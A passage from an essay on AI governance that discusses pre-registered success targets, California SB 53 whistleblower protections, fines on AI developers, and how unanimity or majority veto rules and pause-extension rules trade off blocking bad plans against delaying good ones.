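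The funder could also require her to publish the target. A similar rule for medical trials seems to have changed what researchers reported. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large trials of heart treatments funded by the US government. Of 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Researchers then had to register their main measure of success in advance, and only 2 of the next 25 trials found one. Other improvements in method may explain part of the drop, but advance registration made it much harder to search the results for a success afterwards. Publishing the target would make it similarly hard for her to change what counts as success once she has her results.

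### Whistleblowers and California's SB 53

Employees often know about a problem long before directors or regulators do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report problems at companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not punish covered employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use contracts to prevent such reports. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report that the company has violated SB 53.

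Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must give employees an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, update the employee who made a report every month, and pass reports to directors at least once a quarter. Such a channel could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, when they relied on the chief executive for information and on private screenshots to check it. But a quarter is a long time in AI development, and reports do little good if directors ignore them.

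The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. It leaves out most contractors, engineers on other teams and anyone who goes to a journalist. Other Californian laws protect employees who report illegal conduct more generally, but they may not protect someone who reports a plan that is reckless but legal.

Disclosures to the press have changed a company's behaviour. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, had refused to sign. Within days OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and began releasing former staff from these agreements. SB 53 would now limit such agreements, but it wouldn't protect an employee who took the story to Vox.

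The state can also fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published safety plan. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue, and bad publicity would probably deter the company more than the fine.

### What a veto costs

Requiring several people to agree is the most direct answer to the unilateralist's curse, because it stops the most mistaken person from acting alone. Vasily Arkhipov's refusal mattered in 1962 because, by most accounts, the submarine's captain needed his consent to launch the nuclear torpedo. The pivotal processes that Critch prefers to pivotal acts spread a decision across many institutions for a similar reason.

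Such rules also block good plans. Suppose five people each approve 90% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 90% | 40% |
| Three of five must agree | 99% | 32% |
| All five must agree | 59% | 1% |

A majority vote stops more bad plans than one person would and blocks fewer good ones. Unanimity stops almost every bad plan but also 41% of the good ones. If half of all plans are bad, requiring unanimity instead of a majority is worthwhile only if a bad plan does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a good plan does good. A plan to disable every rival's computers would easily meet that condition, but most research projects wouldn't, and requiring unanimity would mainly slow them down.

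The figures for five people also assume that each person judges independently. If a founder picks four friends who always vote as he does, the first row applies whatever the formal voting rule is.

Delay can harm a project even when nobody rejects it. In 1939, after Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, the government set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of its standards laboratory. The committee agreed to spend $6,000 on materials for experiments. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent Briggs their findings. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over that August to ask why nobody had replied, and learned that Briggs had put the reports in his safe without showing them to the committee. Szilard had been right about the physics, but a cautious official still delayed the project by months that its supporters believed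 they couldn't spare.

A company can limit the delay from false alarms by requiring more agreement to extend a pause than to start one. For example, one safety officer could hold a release for two weeks, but only a majority of directors could extend the hold. A false alarm would then delay the release by two weeks. If the chief executive objected that even two weeks could decide who wins the race and what happens to humanity, the directors could ask for evidence before accepting that estimate.
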